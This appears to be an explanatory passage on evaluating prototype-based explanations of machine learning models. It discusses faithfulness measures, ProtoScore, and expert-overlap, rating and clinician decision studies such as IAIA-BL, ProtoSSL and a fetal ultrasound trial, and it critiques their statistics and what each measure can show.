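An invented retail model shows why sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. Its score starts at 0.1, then rises by 0.6 if a customer has many visits, many active days, or both, and by 0.2 if the customer's spending is high. A customer with all three gets a score of 0.9. One explanation of that score names visits, and another names spending.

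| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Fall | Score without this feature | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Spending | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness give different answers here, and both calculations are correct. Visits are the better explanation by sufficiency because they produce most of the score on their own, but spending is better by comprehensiveness because it has no substitute, whereas active days can replace visits.

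Infidelity doesn't settle which scores are right, because its result depends on which changes the analyst tries. SHAP splits the 0.6 equally between visits and active days, giving each 0.3, and gives spending 0.2. Removing visits or active days alone has no effect, so those two scores look wrong and zeros would do better. Removing both together lowers the model's score by 0.6, exactly as SHAP predicts, and zeros would be badly wrong.

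Shanklin and colleagues argue that people should choose a criterion based on what they use the explanation to assert, and don't think that one criterion is right and the others are faulty. An explanation that lists only "visits" could mean that the prediction depends on visits or that visits are enough to produce it, and each criterion tests a different claim.

Their example is the notice in which American lenders must give people they refuse the "principal reasons" for the decision. Those reasons must describe factors that the lender actually scored. But official guidance lets lenders identify them through more than one comparison, including with all applicants and with those who only just passed. The choice can change the reasons given, because someone's income may be far below the average applicant's but close to that of people who just passed. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed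 comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, but someone also has to justify the choice of profile.

The same applies to the tests on medical images. Covering everything except the matched squares, as Djoumessi and colleagues did, tests sufficiency, while covering the matched squares is closer to a test of comprehensiveness. Their network did well on both, but a network that can recognize a disease from either of two signs could pass the first test and fail the second.

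### What ProtoScore can measure without people

An overall score can hide such disagreements. ProtoScore, the set of tests by Monke and colleagues, computes nine measures for networks with learned prototypes and averages them with equal weight. One is "correctness", the share of cases that get the same prediction as their prototype. Two measure stability under retraining and slight input noise. Five, including the coverage test, concern distances between prototypes, cases and clusters. The last rewards having few prototypes.

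Correctness is the closest of these to faithfulness, but it compares only the predictions, not the reasons for them. In the retailer's example, everyone predicted to join has a prototype that the model also predicts will join, so both models score a perfect 1.

The average can also be higher for a set of prototypes that does worse on correctness. On the heartbeat data, a model that scored 1.00 for correctness averaged 0.59, while one that scored 0.69 for correctness averaged 0.65, mainly because its prototypes covered more of the data. The formula also rewards shorter lists. Cutting a list from ten prototypes to four raises the average by about 0.03, as much as the range among the five models that used the better-scoring method.

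Monke and colleagues leave out agreement with users' prior knowledge because they don't think a program can measure it.

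## What happens when experts judge or use prototypes directly?

Only people can supply that comparison. The least time-consuming approach is for an expert to mark the important part of each image once. A program can then calculate how often a network's prototypes respond to the marked part. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) did this with mammograms (breast X-rays) in *IAIA-BL*.

### Overlap with a radiologist's markings

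IAIA-BL is a version of ProtoPNet that classifies the margin, or edge, of a breast mass as circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (spiky). Its prototypes are small patches of training images, such as one showing a typical group of spikes. A second step converts the scores for the three margin types into a probability of cancer, and a spiky margin raises that probability.

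The team began with an ordinary ProtoPNet, which seemed accurate but relied on parts of the image with no medical relevance. A radiologist therefore marked the informative part of the lesion's margin on 30 images, and the new training procedure penalised prototypes for responding anywhere else. For other training images, the team did the same with a rougher marking that covered the whole lesion.

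A program scores the result by taking the 5 percent of pixels to which a prototype responds most strongly and calculating the share that lies in the marked area. In IAIA-BL, 94 percent of these pixels were inside the lesion, compared with 51 percent in the ordinary ProtoPNet. For the part of the margin that matters for diagnosis, the shares were only 41 percent in IAIA-BL and 24 percent in ProtoPNet.

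Part of this agreement is built in, just as ProtoDash's match on visits is when the kernel includes visits. Training rewarded IAIA-BL, but not ProtoPNet, for responding where the radiologist had drawn. The scores come from test images, so IAIA-BL did learn to find lesions in new patients. But a high score mostly shows that the training worked, and isn't independent evidence that the network reasons like a radiologist.

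Whether 51 percent is a good score depends on how much of the image the lesion fills. The team cropped each mammogram to the lesion and some of its surroundings. If the lesion filled half of the crop, a prototype that responded at random would score about 50 percent.

A prototype can also respond in the right place for the wrong reason. Barnett and colleagues compare this with highlighting a vase in a photograph, which shows that a model found the vase but not how it tells a Roman pattern from an Asian one. IAIA-BL also shows a matching patch from a training image, but a person still has to guess what the two patches have in common. For example, a prototype on a spiky margin might respond to the spikes or only to a sharp change in brightness. Djoumessi and colleagues also point out that ProtoPNet may use more of the image than it highlights.

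Agreement between a model's answers and an expert's is even weaker evidence that they rely on the same features. IAIA-BL's margin labels agreed with the radiologist's at 0.74, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while earlier studies had found 0.48 to 0.65 between pairs of radiologists. This comparison favours the network because a single radiologist labelled the margins in both the training and the test images, so the network could learn that person's habits. An ordinary network without prototypes or markings also reached 0.74, yet according to two heatmap methods, only about half of that network's most important pixels were inside the lesion.

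### Ratings of prototype heart traces

Barnett and colleagues left tests with radiologists to future work. In such tests, it matters exactly what people judge. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, argue for asking separately whether a prototype is understandable, whether it looks like the region it matches in a new image, and whether the final decision makes sense. For instance, a prototype might clearly show a bird's wing, but the network might match it to a patch of sky. They also warn against detailed rating scales, because people disagree about what each point means.

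Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) adapted this design for electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in *ProtoSSL*. They compared two networks that classify a heart trace by its similarity to pieces of real traces. One learned its prototypes from traces labelled with diagnoses. The other, ProtoSSL, first learned 1,000 recurring patterns from unlabelled traces, then matched some of them to diagnoses.

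Seven final-year medical students, all trained to read heart traces, judged 20 test cases covering four diagnoses. They did not know which network had produced which prototype. These are the shares of their answers that were favourable:

| Question | ProtoSSL | Network trained with diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Is the prototype a good example of the diagnosis? | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Do the prototype and the test trace make a convincing match? | 82.9% | 67.9% |

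Both differences have a p-value of 0.0156, the smallest the test can give with seven people, so all seven students must have favoured ProtoSSL on both questions. The result is less certain for other heart traces because the students all judged the same 20 cases. A few poor prototypes that came up repeatedly could account for much of the gap.

The students preferred ProtoSSL, although it was less accurate than the other network. On the full dataset, ProtoSSL scored 0.881 and the other network 0.900, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Song and colleagues suggest that training with diagnoses favours patterns that help separate diagnoses, even if a person wouldn't consider them clear examples.

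Both networks compute their predictions from similarity to their prototypes, so the gap of 25 percentage points reflects a difference in plausibility, not faithfulness. A hospital that used these ratings to choose between them would get more convincing prototypes but slightly worse predictions.

The students also had no mistakes to catch, because both networks had classified all 20 cases correctly and every prototype came from a trace with the diagnosis in question. The students were therefore judging how typical the prototypes looked. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their study measures whether explanations are acceptable, not whether they are useful in a clinic.

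### Estimating the age of a pregnancy

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, did test usefulness. Ten British clinicians (nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar) estimated gestational age, or how far a pregnancy has advanced, from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare it with a growth chart. In the study they had to judge by eye, which they are not trained to do.

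The model, another version of ProtoPNet, assigned each image to one of 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide. Its explanations used heatmaps to show which regions of the image resembled which regions of training images. The original network used too many prototypes to display, so the team removed its weaker connections. Four prototypes then accounted for an average of 80 percent of the model's reasoning, up from 42 percent.

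The clinicians worked through 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart:

1. They saw only the image.
2. They also saw the model's prediction.
3. They saw the prediction and the prototypes behind it.

| | Image only | With prediction | With prediction and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates inside the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
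| Weight of advice | | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The weight of advice is how far a clinician moves from their first estimate toward the model's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A clinician who first guesses 30 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 26 and changes to 27.4 has moved 2.6 of the 4 weeks, a weight of 0.65.

The predictions clearly helped the clinicians, but adding the prototypes made no statistically significant difference to error, agreement or weight of advice. Confidence rose by a statistically significant but small 0.06 of a point, and Nicolson and colleagues note that some clinicians may have felt surer because they were doing the task for the third time. All the clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so practice could also explain part of any improvement in accuracy.

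The study by Nicolson and colleagues was too small to show whether the prototypes affected accuracy. They compared the three stages with a test designed for separate groups, although the same ten clinicians took part in each stage. They also list how much each clinician's error changed, which makes a paired comparison possible. The average improvement is 1.4 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse (p ≈ 0.35). That range includes both a worthwhile benefit and a small harm.

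### Ten clinicians, ten reactions

When the prototypes appeared, six clinicians became more accurate and four less. The changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. For five of the ten, the paper also gives the share of estimates that fell inside the model's range:

| Clinician | Inside the range, prediction only | Inside the range, with prototypes | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
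| 0 | 49% | 98% | 7.1 days better |
| 1 | 29% | 37% | 7.1 days better |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 1.1 days better |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 days worse |
| 8 | 97% | 69% | 4.4 days worse |

Much of this variation seems to come from how closely people followed the model. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so a clinician who copied it more would usually improve. Clinician 0 reported that the prototypes increased their trust and understanding, and went from following the model half the time to nearly always. Clinician 8 lost interest in the model after seeing the prototypes and stopped revealing its predictions. Clinicians 4 and 6 already followed the model every time, so they had little room to change.

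A misleading but persuasive explanation could therefore have reduced the error just as much. The study would have needed another condition, in which clinicians saw the same predictions with randomly chosen prototypes, to separate persuasion from understanding.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance. They counted a response as appropriate if the clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than the clinician's first guess, and did not move towards it otherwise. The share of appropriate responses rose from 65.8 to 69.2 percent, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.3). With the prototypes, clinicians made the mistake of ignoring a better estimate from the model more often than the mistake of following a worse one.

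Clinicians who rated the explanations as helpful tended to reduce their error (r = −0.74 between the rating and the change in error). They may have been able to tell that the prototypes were helping, or those who liked the model may have both followed it more and rated its explanations more highly. Nothing the team recorded before the third stage, such as age, experience or attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit.

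Trust did not increase. Average agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 out of 5, though the rise was not significant (p = 0.084). Nicolson and colleagues suspect the explanations clashed with the way some clinicians judge age by eye. One clinician complained that the heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". The same clinician thought that part of the skull had too many artefacts to analyse by eye, but that the algorithm might be able to analyse it.

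The clinician could see that the model was using an unexpected region, but had no way to tell whether it had found a sign that people miss or was responding to noise. Altering that part of the image and running the model again would have been more informative than asking more clinicians.

No single explanation was likely to satisfy all ten experts, because they did not all look for the same things, despite sharing a profession. They marked an average of 2.8 features per image as ones they had used themselves, and each used about eight different features over the whole set. The written criteria that other researchers have collected from experts also differ within a profession.

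### Does a mismatch make people look harder?

Karolczak and Stefanowski describe prototypes as "cognitive forcing functions", which are interventions that make people stop and think before they accept a machine's advice. They expect people to think more carefully when a prototype clashes with their own mental picture.

The paper cites research that found that interventions designed to reduce overreliance on AI can do so, but the claim that prototypes have the same effect is the paper's own inference. It assumes that a mismatch reliably triggers closer analysis, but later concedes that the cognitive benefits are largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings. It calls for studies of "constructive distrust", which would measure whether an explanation prompts people to think harder when the model is wrong.

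The closest experiment is in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025). It recruited 98 English speakers to check a network that reads handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each participant saw 36 digits, half of which the network had misread, and judged whether the network had read each one correctly. Each digit appeared next to three training examples of the class the network had predicted.

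One group saw the examples nearest to the digit in the network's representation, and the other saw examples close to a typical member of the predicted class. To find the second set, Ford and Keane's method builds a typical image from the median of each pixel, estimates which regions matter most for the class, and chooses the training images that differ least from the typical image in those regions.

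| | Nearest examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong predictions (5 = surely correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right predictions | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Typical examples made errors easier to spot without making people doubt correct answers. If the network mistakes a badly written 4 for a 6, the examples nearest to that 4 will be 6s that look rather like it, so the error seems reasonable. The same 4 looks out of place beside three typical 6s.

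Typical examples were better than the nearest ones for catching the network's mistakes, but they reveal less about its reasons. The nearest examples give some idea of why it confused the two digits, whereas typical ones mainly show what a 6 looks like. The formula that ranks the typical examples doesn't include the digit under examination, so two very different digits with the same prediction can get the same three examples.

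The experiment supports only part of Karolczak and Stefanowski's claim. People noticed mismatches between images on the screen and judged better as a result, but they had no long-standing mental picture of a Kannada digit to compare with a prototype. They also answered faster with typical examples, which one would not expect if mismatches had pushed them into slow, careful analysis. Every participant saw some kind of example, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done with none, or with an ordinary chart of the ten digits.

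The participants in the ultrasound study did have professional knowledge, but the clashes didn't reliably lead to scrutiny. Clinician 8 responded by ignoring the model, even though it was usually better than the clinician's own judgement. The average time per image rose from 17.2 to 19.6 seconds when the prototypes appeared, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66). Nicolson and colleagues did not aim to measure how carefully people thought, so this is weak evidence against the claim.

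Mismatches are useful only if they are more common when the model is wrong, and even then, acting on them can do harm. Suppose a bank's network makes 100 decisions, of which 10 are wrong. The prototypes look odd to a loan officer in 6 of the 10 wrong decisions and in 18 of the 90 right ones. The chance of an error is therefore 25 percent when the prototypes look odd, compared with 10 percent overall, which is a good reason to investigate. But an officer who reversed all 24 decisions would correct 6 errors and introduce 18. The benefit depends on what the officer does after noticing the mismatch, and an officer with no further information about the applicant may have little to investigate.

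### What the different measures capture

In the five-level scheme of Le and colleagues, expert judgements of prototypes belong to level 4 and their effect on clinicians' decisions to level 5. A good result at either level can come about without a faithful explanation:

| Measure | What it tells us | How an unfaithful explanation could do well |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with expert markings | Whether the highlighted regions are where experts would look | The highlighting method copies the experts' markings, whatever the model uses. |
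| Ratings | Whether people find the prototypes typical and the matches convincing | The method picks textbook examples. |
| Decision studies | Whether people do a task better with the prototypes | The prototypes persuade people to follow an accurate model. |

These measures can't substitute for one another. Ford and Keane's participants judged more accurately with typical examples, but they did not find them more helpful or trust the system more. The researchers would have concluded from a satisfaction survey alone that the new method made no difference. In the ultrasound study, helpfulness ratings did go along with better estimates, but researchers can't assume this in advance.

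A decision study can reveal more if it compares prototypes with random examples and with no examples. A bank could take past applications with known outcomes, including many that its network misjudged, and randomly assign its loan officers to three groups. The first would see only the network's predictions, and the second would also see ProtoDash's prototypes. In place of the prototypes, the third would see random real applicants with the same predicted label, presented in exactly the same way.

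The bank should then report the officers' accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions. If the prototypes improved accuracy only where the network was right, they probably just made the officers more willing to agree with it. An improvement where the network was wrong would be evidence of constructive distrust, provided the officers did not also start rejecting correct predictions. If randomly picked applicants worked as well as prototypes, the benefit would have come from seeing any examples, and the bank would not need ProtoDash.
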